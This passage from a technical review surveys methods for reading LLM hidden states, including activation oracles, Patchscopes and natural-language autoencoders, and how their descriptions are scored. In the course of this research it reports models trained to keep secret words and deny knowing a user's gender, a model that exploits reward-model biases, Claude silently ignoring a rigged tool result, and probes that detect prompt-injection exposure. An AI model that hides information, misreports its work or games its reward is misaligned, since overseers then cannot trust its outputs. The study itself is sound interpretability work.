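| Board game | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

With both models trained, the LatentQA verbalizer's average rose from zero to 0.24, close to the probe's 0.25. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer's success may owe more to knowledge it shares with the target than to an ability to read states. The other experiment supports this conclusion more strongly than the match with the probe does, because neither verbalizer's average fell when the target model knew nothing about the invented people. The two experiments may not have used exactly the same people, so the small differences mean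 little, but these numbers show no sign that the target's knowledge contributed.

The verbalizer could have recovered a name from the states and recalled that person's biography, which would be text inversion again, or it could have guessed among the values it had learned. Guessing would score reasonably well here, because the most common of ten values must belong to at least a tenth of the people, and Patchscopes still gets one attempt per layer. If the 40 test people were new to the verbalizer, as the split implies, guessing is more likely. Either way, a user who read "Veloria" in the output would credit the target model with a fact it had never learned.

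A probe has no world knowledge, so Li and colleagues consider its predictions more likely to come from the states. They are probably right, but a probe can also learn to always predict the most common value. A score of 0.18 on country is not far above what that strategy would score, so it is only weak evidence that the states encode the country in a form a linear probe can use.

### Activation oracles on the same kind of test

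Karvonen and colleagues recreated the shuffled version because the original was not public. They preferred it to the invented version because its words are familiar to the verbalizer and its names give no clue to the attributes. Their dataset has 100 people and 50,000 training texts. For each target model, they trained an oracle on the original model's states, then applied it, without further training, to a copy of that model they had fine-tuned on the biographies. The input was again "My name is" and a name, and the oracle answered open questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

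On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for an oracle trained on the full mixture. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%, with no clear difference between oracles trained on different mixtures. For comparison, Li and colleagues' LatentQA verbalizer averaged under 4% on their shuffled version.

An accuracy of 14% is low, but guessing would probably score lower. Many values in the dataset belong to only three to five of the 100 people, so naming one of these for everyone would be right 3% to 5% of the time. A few popular sports or foods may be more common, and an oracle that has learned to give short, typical answers would score higher by naming them. Better guessing could therefore explain part of the difference between 5% and 14%. Karvonen and colleagues also ran a version with two answer choices, in which the full oracle clearly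 beat both Patchscopes and an oracle trained only on LatentQA data on all four models.

Nobody knows what a perfect reader would score. Karvonen and colleagues could not train a probe for comparison because too few people share each value, so they cite the 25% that probes reached on Li and colleagues' invented version. The fine-tuned models' grasp of the planted facts also depends on the question format. They answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy, but scored only about 55% on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where chance is 50%. On Qwen and Llama, the oracle did better on the yes-or-no questions than the model whose states it was reading. If that result holds up, the states contain information that the model fails to use when answering yes-or-no questions.

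### Secret words and hidden traits

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a different kind of secret, using 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B that Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned to play the game Taboo. Each copy gives clues to one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. The training texts don't contain the word either, so the model has to infer it from the clues. Karvonen and colleagues asked the model for its word, which it refused to give. They then gave the oracle the model's hidden states along with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

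They ran two more tests of this type. One used models trained to treat every user as male, or every user as female, while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other used a model that follows an instruction written in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, without disclosing it. The oracle scored 59% on this test, against 52% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. This test is weaker evidence of privileged information, because the encoded instruction is in the prompt and anyone who can decode base64 can read it.

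Planted traits are harder to score than planted words because a trait has no single correct name. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, or bad medical advice, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. An agent based on GPT-5, which could also talk to both models, read ten of these descriptions and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. A separate model graded the hypothesis from 1 (no valid information) to 5. The agent averaged about 2 with the oracle's help, the same as with an existing tool for comparing models and slightly better than when it could only talk to the models.

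A grade of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the training, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues argue that higher grades may not have been possible, since only one of the six models misbehaved outside its subject. But the rubric awards a 3 for naming the subject and hinting that something is wrong, and the models still gave bad advice within their subjects, so a description that mentioned recklessness could perhaps have led to a higher grade. The grade is also only indirect evidence of any one description's accuracy, because it was given to the agent, which had other sources of information.

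Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three of the four tasks (the secret-keeping tests and this one).

### Why the results differ

Training data is the best-supported explanation. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on LatentQA data did poorly on both PersonaQA and secret words. Adding yes-or-no classification tasks helped, and adding nearby-word prediction helped a great deal. Karvonen and colleagues then held the number of examples at 400,000 and gave 60% of them to word prediction. This mixture beat one without word prediction on most measures, so variety helped even without more data. Training on the full million examples did better still. But the benefit of the wider mixture depends on the model and the task. On the Gemma and Llama secret-keepers, an oracle trained only on LatentQA data was already about as good as the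 best earlier methods of looking inside a model.

The choice of layer probably affects scores too. Karvonen and colleagues took states from halfway through the target model. Their accuracy on the secrets fell when they used states from 75% of the model's depth, and their accuracy on ordinary classification was much worse at 10% or below. Li and colleagues averaged their PersonaQA scores over many layers, including a few in the first 10%. Averaging made little difference for known facts (LatentQA scored 0.79 on currencies across layers and 0.78 at layer 15), but those questions need only the input text, which is still present in early layers. A planted fact can appear in a state only after the model has retrieved it.

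The number of states does not explain the disagreement over PersonaQA, since both groups supplied the states of every token, but it has a large effect on secret words. An oracle trained only on LatentQA data named 4.4% of the words from all the states and 21.6% from only the state at the token that opens the assistant's reply. This gain is as large as the full oracle's lead over the best earlier method. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar pattern with NLAs on 20 secret-keeping versions of Qwen3-8B. Their NLA described the state at the start of the reply, and Claude Opus 4.8 guessed three words from the description. The secret appeared in descriptions far more often at that token than at any other, and averaging the state with more of its neighbours steadily lowered the score.

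This suggests why a secret word may be easier to recover than an imaginary person's favourite food. A model must use the word when it is about to give a clue, but it doesn't have to use the food just after processing "My name is Ahmed Hassan". No experiment has tested this explanation, for example by taking PersonaQA states from a prompt just before the model must give the answer. The target models also differ. The 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5 may reflect how that model learned the biographies, or differences in how Karvonen and colleagues trained its oracle.

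### Injected concepts

Researchers can also plant content in the hidden state directly, without training the target model. Bazzani and Mossing did this with 58 concepts. For each one, Claude wrote 64 pairs of contrasting passages, and the researchers used Qwen3-8B's states on these pairs to construct a vector $v$ that represents the concept. They then ran the model on unrelated educational web pages and changed the state at every position in layer 12:

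$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, m\, v,$$

where $v$ has length 1, $m$ is the median length of a state in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, the value behind their main scores, the added vector is about as long as a typical state. The model carried on computing from the altered states, the NLA described the result, and another Claude model judged whether the description was noticeably about the concept or drifting towards it. The score is the share of descriptions that pass.

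This design avoids the main doubt about PersonaQA, because the researchers put the content into the state themselves. The web page contains no clue to that content, so text inversion can't recover it. The researchers still need to check that each vector represents the concept it is labeled with. For example, they excluded xylophones because adding that vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones.

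A low score can still reflect what happens to a concept between the layer where it is injected and the layer the NLA reads. The standard NLA reads layer 24 and was trained only on that layer, yet it named concepts more reliably when Bazzani and Mossing gave it states from layer 12 or 18. The later layers may have transformed the concept or partly overwritten it. A version of the NLA that reads 28 layers together was more sensitive, which the researchers call unsurprising because its input includes the layers just after the injection. It also recovered more of six secret words that had been easier to decode from early layers with the standard NLA.

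An accurate description of a state can conflict with an accurate description of the text. Bazzani and Mossing gave their NLAs a short final phase of training in which a judge rewarded claims that fitted the document and penalised false ones. The descriptions became more accurate about the text but mentioned injected concepts less often. This is probably because a judge that saw only the document would count a mention of the injected concept as an error, even though the concept was in the state. The NLAs still recovered secret words about as well as before.

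A high score may also overstate how well the NLA's verbalizer reads hidden states. The verbalizer began as a copy of Qwen3-8B, and the researchers chose vectors that push Qwen to talk about a concept. Such a vector might also push the verbalizer to talk about that concept when it receives the state. The description would be correct, but this would not show that the verbalizer can read subtler content that has no such effect on what a model writes.

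### Do planted facts resemble learned ones?

No experiment here directly compares planted facts with facts a model learned in ordinary training, and there are reasons to expect differences in both directions.

Planted facts may be easier to detect than knowledge a model acquires gradually alongside everything else. Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in a model's states, even on unrelated text. A verbalizer could pick up these traces without being able to read gradually acquired knowledge. The training data for the Taboo and gender models was 90% general chat, to weaken the traces. Karvonen and colleagues still caution that each of their models differs from the original in only a few ways, whereas training a commercial assistant changes many things together. Injecting a concept is even further from normal operation because it adds one strong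 vector at every position.

Planted facts may be harder to read in other respects. The models that could state an imaginary person's favourite food in one format but not in another had been trained on 500 biographies and interviews, all written to state the same six facts. Llama's training data presumably mentions the dollar in far more varied contexts, so Llama may represent it more robustly. The verbalizer is also worse equipped to read planted facts than most real ones. It is a copy of the target before fine-tuning, so it represents the dollar as the target does but has no representation of Veloria. Its failure on Veloria therefore doesn't show that it would fail to read "dollar" from a state.

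Li and colleagues suggest using facts recent enough that only the target model's training data includes them. These facts would not need to be planted, since the target would have learned them in ordinary training. They propose checking whether the verbalizer, on inputs that the two models answer differently, switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's states. A switch would be evidence that the verbalizer is using those states.

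## Checking descriptions against linear probes

A linear probe can check descriptions of an ordinary model's states, whereas a planted fact provides a known answer only for a model that researchers have altered. If a description of $h_8^{16}$ places the trip from Dallas in Texas, a researcher can run the same vector through a probe that separates Texas from France. Unlike a verbalizer, the probe can add little knowledge of its own. But its output is only a second reading of the state, which can also be wrong.

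### What agreement and disagreement show

| | The description mentions Texas | The description omits Texas |
|---|---|---|
| The probe detects Texas | The state probably carries the information, so the claim has support. The verbalizer may still have guessed it. | The description is incomplete on this point. Its other claims may be true. |
| The probe does not detect Texas | The claim has no support. The verbalizer may have invented or inferred it, or the probe may have missed it. | This is weak evidence that the state lacks the information, since both readers may have missed it. |

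Agreement with a probe is weaker evidence that a description is accurate if the probe has learned something other than what its label suggests. A probe trained on texts about Texas might detect the names of Texan cities. It would respond to any trace of "Dallas" in the hidden state at "Paris", even if the target model represented Paris as the French capital. Testing the probe on sentences about people who fly from Dallas to France would expose this problem.

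In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a tool result, such as an email an AI agent has just opened, contains an attacker's instructions. They then scored 128 candidate statements by how closely the model's own preference for each one followed the probe's output and how well that preference predicted the attacks. The obvious statement, that there is a risk of prompt injection, did not rank first for any of the eight models, and it ranked 87th for one. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." A description that mentioned such a directive might fit the probe's signal well, but a grader who used the probe's label could mark it as missing the attack. The rankings rest on correlations and on the models' answers about themselves,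 so they don't establish what the probes detect.

The same experiments show that a model's hidden states can contain information that the model doesn't act on. On attacks, tasks and instructions that were absent from their training, the probes scored a state produced under attack higher than one produced without an attack 93% to 98% of the time. Yet Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's task in 47% of trials in the hardest settings. A description that reported the attack would have been true of many of these states but would not have reliably predicted what the model did next.

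A probe that detects nothing is harder to interpret. It may have had too few training examples, or the model may store the information in a nonlinear form. The model may also have changed since the probe was trained. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained probes on small language models and then continued to train the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' accuracy fell almost to chance. A simple mapping from the new states back to the old ones restored the accuracy completely, so the states still contained the information.

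A probe can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. If a probe assigns 95% probability to France, that is evidence against "Texas", but a probe that assigns 40% to France and 35% to Texas provides almost no evidence either way. Marking "Texas" wrong because France ranked first would penalise the description for the probe's weakness.

### Patchscopes against trained probes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with probes on the 12 relations from their test of known facts. For each relation and each layer of GPT-J, they trained a logistic probe to predict the answer, such as "dollar", from the state at the last token of the subject. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six relations and significantly less accurate on one. The table shows these seven, with accuracy averaged over layers.

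| Relation | Probe | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 5% | 48% |
| Food's country of origin | 5% | 64% |
| Task done with a tool | 10% | 48% |
| Country's currency | 18% | 51% |
| Colour of a fruit's skin | 36% | 71% |
| Phase of a substance | 74% | 92% |
| Category an object belongs to | 66% | 55% |

Patchscopes and the probes were scored differently, so these results don't show that the probes missed information in the states. Patchscopes got credit if the answer appeared in the output from any insertion layer, whereas a probe got credit only if it ranked the correct answer first. The probes also had very little training data. Six of the 12 relations had fewer than 40 examples each, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues held out a third of the examples at a time for testing, which left at most 26 per relation for training.

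A probe can also output only answers that appear in its training examples. Few people run more than one company, so the probe may often have been unable to output the right chief executive, whatever the hidden state contained. It did much better on relations with few possible answers, such as the phase of a substance or an athlete's position (76%, against 72% for Patchscopes).

Patchscopes needs no training data and has an open vocabulary. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present both as advantages, and they are advantages for someone who wants a readable answer.

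The results by layer suggest that the verbalizer's own knowledge may also have helped. Patchscopes consistently beat the probes in early layers, and almost all the cases where it did worse were in later ones. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that later states shift towards predicting the next token, which makes the attribute harder to extract. The early lead may be less to the method's credit, because an early state at "States" may encode little more than the country's name. A probe that finds no currency there would then be correct, but the verbalizer could still produce "dollar" because it has many layers left in which to retrieve it.

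### Activation oracles and the choice of metric

Activation oracles can answer the same yes-or-no questions that researchers train probes on, so the two can be compared more directly. An early test was on sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. The experimenters chose moral dilemmas on which Qwen3-32B changed its answer when the prompt hinted at the user's preference, and asked an oracle whether the user had influenced each response. The oracle reached an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a probe on the same states.

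AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures how well a set of scores ranks positive cases above negative ones. If $s^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen positive case and $s^-$ the score of a randomly chosen negative case, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-).$$

Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold between "Yes" and "No". Suppose an oracle assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.40 and 0.30 for two influenced responses, and 0.35 and 0.20 for two uninfluenced ones. Every probability is below 0.5, so it answers "No" four times and has an accuracy of 0.50. But the influenced response has the higher probability in three of the four possible influenced-uninfluenced pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

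Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles based on Qwen models often answered "No" regardless of the question. On a sycophancy task built from the same collection of dilemmas, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. They conclude that the near-chance results of the earlier test were largely due to poor calibration, and they recommend AUC for yes-or-no questions.

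Their argument explains a low accuracy, but the earlier figure of 0.60 was already an AUC. A general preference for "No" doesn't lower an AUC computed from the oracle's probabilities, because it leaves the ranking intact. The argument would apply if the experimenters had computed the AUC from the written answers, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. The AUC would then equal the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, and an oracle that nearly always answers "No" would score about 0.5. The argument also doesn't explain well why the same test gave an AUC of 0.55 for predicting whether the model was about to answer A or B.

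The small sample may explain more of the gap. The sycophancy test used ten prompts with a hint and ten without. With one response per prompt, an AUC of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.13, so it is compatible with both guessing and the 0.83 that Bauer and colleagues found. The probe's 0.77 is also unreliable, because the experimenters scored the probe on its own training data. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a small set of examples, and the experimenters acknowledged that the figure was probably too high. The comparison doesn't establish that the probe detected anything the oracle missed.

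Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles specifically on a set of difficult questions about models' reasoning and compared them with linear probes. The oracles matched the probes fairly consistently but never significantly outperformed them, even though a verbalizer can do far more computation than a probe. Perhaps the states contained little more information relevant to these questions, or perhaps the training taught the oracles to read only what a probe can read.

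The AUC of 0.83 measures how well the oracle's probabilities rank the responses. Its answers are always "No", so a reader can't use them to tell which responses the user influenced. To use the ranking, the reader would need labelled examples to set a new threshold, and training a probe also requires labelled examples.

### Training a model so that probes can check it

A probe can check only claims about information that it can read. Dingeto used small models trained on fixed-template stories to measure how much this matters. Each story named a person, a place and an object before the point where Dingeto saved the hidden state, and an activity and an ending after it. A verbalizer stated all five, and a separate probe predicted each one from the same state. Dingeto flagged a claim as false if its probe was more than 90% confident in a different word, and left it unjudged if the probe was less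 confident than that.

Of 1,200 claims about people, places and objects, 733 were false. The probes flagged 27 of these as false and flagged none of the true claims, but they could not assess 63% of all the claims. The lack of a flag was therefore very weak evidence that a claim was true.

Dingeto's solution is to train the target model so that probes can read more of it. The method, called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), attaches simple linear predictors, or heads, to one hidden layer during training. The model then minimises

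$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{heads}},$$

where the first term is the usual error in predicting the next token, the second is the heads' error in reading the chosen content, and $w$ sets how much the second counts. On story models trained this way, a new verbalizer made no false claims about the person, place or object. It still got 706 of 800 claims about the activity and ending wrong, since the model had not yet processed those words. The probes were not confident about any of these claims, so they flagged none of them.

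The larger experiment used Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. Dingeto continued its training with added heads. Some were trained to detect from layer 6 which of 64 chosen words had occurred in the last 64 tokens, and others to identify the token eight positions back. Dingeto also trained a control model on the same text without the heads. Because the heads and the model could have adapted to each other, Dingeto used newly trained probes to measure what was readable from the hidden states.

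This precaution mattered in a version with 512 words. The heads reached a low error by always predicting that a word was absent, which is nearly always right for a rare word. New probes could read nothing extra. As with the oracles that answered "No", a good score on a lopsided set of questions hid a failure to tell positive cases from negative ones. Giving more weight to cases where a word was present fixed this.

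Dingeto then trained verbalizers on both models in the same way as an NLA and checked every word they stated against the text.

| | Control model | RECAP model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of new probes on the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of the verbalizer's stated words that were true | 0.00–0.06 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Share of the words present that the verbalizer stated | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| AUC of a probe in ranking true claims above false ones | 0.82 | 0.96 |

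The verbalizer for the RECAP model made fewer claims but found four times as large a share of the words that were present, which greater caution alone would not explain. Any harm to the model's next-token prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

More than half of the words the verbalizer stated were still false. A probe set to find the same share of the words present was right about 80% of the time, compared with 44% to 63% for the verbalizers Dingeto tried. To find out where the information was lost, Dingeto rebuilt the verbalizer and examined its hidden state just before it began to write. The chosen words could be read there with about 80% precision, but only 56% to 63% of the words it then wrote were true. The information had reached the verbalizer but was lost when it wrote the description. Using a larger verbalizer and directly rewarding true statements did not help.

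The last row of the table shows how well the probe checks descriptions. Given one true and one false claim from the verbalizer, the probe assigned the higher probability to the true one 96% of the time. When used to flag false claims on the RECAP model, it caught 93% of them, and 87% of its flags were correct. The control model's 0.82 is also well above chance, so a probe can help rank claims even when nobody has trained the target model to be readable.

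The difference between the models grew when Dingeto simulated a dishonest editor who replaced a true word with an absent one chosen to keep the description's reconstruction score high. The AUC was 0.95 on the RECAP model and 0.51, about chance, on the control. Editing the description doesn't change the hidden state that the probe reads, but this helps only if the probe can read the relevant content from that state.

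These results apply only to the 64 chosen words. For the next 64 most common words, which the heads had not covered, the probe's AUC against randomly chosen false words was 0.66 on the RECAP model and 0.70 on the control. The heads also need a correct label for every training example. It is easy to label whether a word has occurred in the text, but anyone with the text can check that without a probe. A probe would be much more useful for checking a claim about which Paris the model represents, but nobody has the labels to train the heads for it.

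RECAP also changes the model under study, so it can't be used to score descriptions of an existing model without further training. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the heads, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps, although applying the heads at every tenth step preserved much of it. Replacing the states at the layer in question barely changed the model's behaviour, so the words RECAP makes readable may have almost no effect on what the model does.

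### Sparse autoencoder features as a looser check

In a model without special training, probes can verify broad themes more easily than details. Dingeto trained probes on states from Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary open model with a publicly released NLA. After correction for guessing, the probes identified the general subject of the text about 18% of the time and specific facts about 6% of the time. A probe's failure to detect a specific claim in an NLA description is therefore weak evidence against that claim.

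With sparse autoencoders, researchers can check many themes at once without choosing the properties in advance or training a probe for each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the features active in a state supported the NLA's description of it. They found strong overall agreement but caution that agreement is hard to measure precisely, because the descriptions tend to be more specific than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history would support the claim that a text concerns the Joseon dynasty, but it would give the same general support to a false claim that the text names a particular king. The researchers found many false details of this kind in descriptions that the features supported overall.

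Agreement is more informative when the feature is as specific as the claim. In one of their case studies, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers rigged the tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They then used sparse autoencoder features to trace which parts of the computation influenced the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude processed the original problem, and it influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. This supports the description and shows that the model used the information, which a probe alone could not show.

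Like a failed probe, a missing sparse autoencoder feature does not prove that a description is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had read invented research documents about biases in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these biases from the documents and had then learned to exploit them. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. NLA descriptions mentioned reward-model bias, so a grader who relied on the features would have marked a correct claim as unsupported. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so the mentions could have come from its own knowledge rather than from the hidden states.

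## Language models as judges of descriptions

A probe or a sparse autoencoder feature can check a claim only if it covers the claim's subject. If a description of $h_8^{16}$ adds that the driver is on her way to a wedding, a researcher would need a probe for weddings to check it. An LLM judge can compare a claim on any subject with the input text, and it can check thousands of descriptions. But it judges claims against the text, not the hidden state, and it makes mistakes.

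### From a description to a score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge NLA descriptions, and Bazzani and Mossing used Claude Opus 4.8. Their procedures are similar and can be combined as follows:

1. Generate a description of one state. Bazzani and Mossing took one from a random position in each of 1,000 documents (668 web pages and 332 chatbot conversations).
2. Have the judge split the description into separate claims. Set aside predictions about how the text will continue and claims that nobody can check.
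3. Have the judge compare each remaining claim with the text up to that position and mark it correct or incorrect.
4. Have the judge mark how specific each claim is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues distinguish themes, named entities and details such as quotations. Bazzani and Mossing skip this step.
5. Divide the number of correct claims by the number marked either correct or incorrect.

How a description is split into claims in step 2 affects its score. If the judge treats "a two-hour drive from Dallas to Houston" as one claim, that claim is false for the running example. If the description is split into the duration, the starting point and the destination, two of the claims are true and one is false. Percentages from researchers who split descriptions differently are therefore hard to compare.

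A judge can also accidentally correct a claim while extracting it. It might turn "Paris, the capital of Texas" into "Paris, a city in Texas" and then mark the corrected version as true. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), which deals with answers from ordinary chat models, guards against this by prompting the extractor to copy every claim exactly as written, even if it is implausible or self-contradictory.

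Haiku judged that the input text supported the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes more often than its claims about specific details. One thematic claim was "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records". Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that does not appear in the passage. Checking such a claim can require outside knowledge. If a passage cited the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty in English, the judge would need to know that *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* is the Korean title of the same work. A single grade for the whole description would hide these differences between claims. Dingeto also judged claims one at a time, using 1,517 claims from a publicly released NLA.

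As NLA training went on, the descriptions reported more of the information that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected the states to contain, but the share of false claims stayed roughly flat. The descriptions improved on five tests for expected information, although some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and being sceptical of individual facts.

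These results apply only to claims about the input text. A verbalizer that produces false quotations may also falsely attribute plans or suspicions to the model, but nobody knows whether it does so at the same rate.

### Why accuracy alone rewards vagueness

Consider two descriptions of the state at "Paris" in "She drove two hours from Dallas to Paris":

| Description | Claims | True claims | Accuracy |
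|---|---|---|---|
| "A woman drove somewhere. She set out from Dallas. The trip took two hours. Her name is Karen. She is going to a wedding." | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| "The text is about travel." | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The second description has the better score, but it would be equally true of millions of other texts. The first makes five claims, three of them true and useful, but its reader can't tell which three. A useful score has to penalise both vagueness and false claims, because scoring only accuracy favours the vague verbalizer, and counting only true claims favours one that makes as many guesses as possible.

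One solution is to measure completeness as well. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, do this for proper nouns and numbers. Let $P$ be the share of those in the description that also occur in the text, and $R$ the share of those in the text that also occur in the description. Their score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The text about the drive contains "two", "Dallas" and "Paris", while the first description contains "two", "Dallas" and "Karen". Both $P$ and $R$ are 2/3, so $F_1$ is also 2/3. The vague description has no names or numbers and scores 0. But a perfect copy of the input would score 1, so measuring completeness against the text rewards text inversion.

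Zhao and colleagues also tested verbalizers on 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, each giving a patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and one finding. They compared their own method, AVPO, with three verbalizers trained to answer questions directly. AVPO first reconstructs a text from the hidden state, and a separate model then answers from that text. AVPO's second training phase teaches it to prefer reconstructions with high judge ratings and $F_1$ scores. The table shows how often each method gave the correct name and how often it invented one.

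| Method | Correct name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% |
| UAV, an earlier verbalizer | 8% | 87% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% |
| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% |

LatentQA gave the most correct names, while AVPO invented far fewer names. Neither measure is enough on its own to judge a method. For example, a model that answered the questions with no information about the patient invented none, because it never gave a name. The answer format also affects the comparison. A verbalizer trained to answer every question will probably give a name when asked for one, whereas AVPO's answering model can respond that the reconstructed text doesn't contain one.

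### Scoring both faults in activation oracles

Activation oracles also give many vague answers. The researchers who ran the early sycophancy test asked an oracle 77 questions about a model's reasoning on problems in mathematics, physics and logic. Claude Opus judged 38 of the answers (49.4%) to be vague or generic. These answers were often impossible to prove wrong, so a score that penalized only false claims would have counted them as successes.

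Bauer and colleagues built AObench to measure both problems. It contains eleven tests. In one, a judge assesses whether an answer is concrete, specific to the problem and falsifiable, and in another, whether it is obviously wrong in context. Other tests have definite answers, such as a secret word or the numbers in a sum. They adjust the overall score for chance, so guessing should yield about zero.

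The original oracle recipe scored 0.244 overall, and the full set of improvements raised this to 0.435. The largest single gain, to 0.310, came from replacing the LatentQA training data. For the new data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. It chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the model's states at that point. The remaining gains came from using states from several layers, training on text the target model had written, and injecting the states more strongly.

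Bauer and colleagues found that the new data made answers more specific but at first also made hallucinations, or invented details, more frequent. They attribute this to the specificity, since a concrete claim is easier to catch when it is wrong. With the later changes, the hallucination score (higher is better) rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The chance-adjusted specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205.

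The hallucination score measures more than invention. It averages the judge's verdict on obviously wrong answers with three other tests of whether the oracle can identify the subject of a problem, notice that a problem lacks necessary information, and predict a hidden number. An oracle may fail to notice missing information without inventing anything, either because it could not read the state or because the state did not contain the answer.

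The number of states also affects accuracy. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the final state and 2.10 when it received the last 50. They also found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of states supplied. They suggest the relevant information is spread over many tokens, and use at least 20 states per question by default in AObench.

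More states also make text inversion easier, as Li and colleagues found with their inverter. With 50 states, the oracle outscored Qwen3-8B answering from the full text, which is some evidence that inversion doesn't fully explain the oracle's scores. But the oracle had training that Qwen3-8B lacked. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks with the text in place of the states, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They were too unsure of this run to treat it as strong evidence. If the result holds up, the oracle's higher scores don't show that it extracts information unavailable from the text.

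AObench includes a test for this problem. It takes hidden states from identical tokens that followed different passages, gives them to the oracle, and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. An oracle that recovered only the words at those positions would fail, but one could still pass by recovering words that attention had carried forward from the earlier passages.

### Rewarding true claims during training

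Researchers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the verbalizer. Bazzani and Mossing did this in the short final phase of their NLAs' training, which lasted 50 rounds. For each state, Opus 4.8 received the document up to that point, four sampled continuations of it, and a shuffled group of descriptions. It compared claims about the text with the document and claims about what would come next with the continuations, then gave each description an accuracy score $s$ from 1 to 9. The training added

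$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

to the usual reward for reconstruction, with $\beta = 0.0213$, so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in reward.

With sampled continuations, the judge can check more claims. If several of them mention Texas, for example, that is some evidence for the claim that the model was expecting a sentence about Texas. The evidence is indirect, because a model can produce a continuation that was not yet settled at the earlier position.

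The rubric tries to prevent vagueness. Specific correct claims earn high credit and false ones cost heavily, while statements that are true but uninformative earn almost nothing. This doesn't remove the incentive to be vague. Suppose that a specific claim earns $g$ if it is true and loses $c$ if it is false, and that the verbalizer's chance of being right is $p$. Including the claim raises the expected reward only if

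$$pg > (1-p)c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{g+c}.$$

If a false claim loses as many points as a true one gains, including a claim raises a verbalizer's expected score only when the verbalizer is right more than half the time. If a false claim loses twice as many points, the verbalizer has to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

Bazzani and Mossing observed this kind of retreat when they penalised false claims throughout training. False claims became less common, but apparently because the descriptions were vaguer and more hedged. For example, one source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the penalty throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting". When they used the reward only for the short final phase, accuracy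 improved substantially and Opus's vagueness rating for the descriptions rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

A simpler reward does not need a judge. An unreviewed post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, describes an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B. An LLM judge found about 90% of the specific claims in the NLA's descriptions unsupported. The post's author then added a reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that appear in the input text. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, and reconstruction did not get worse.

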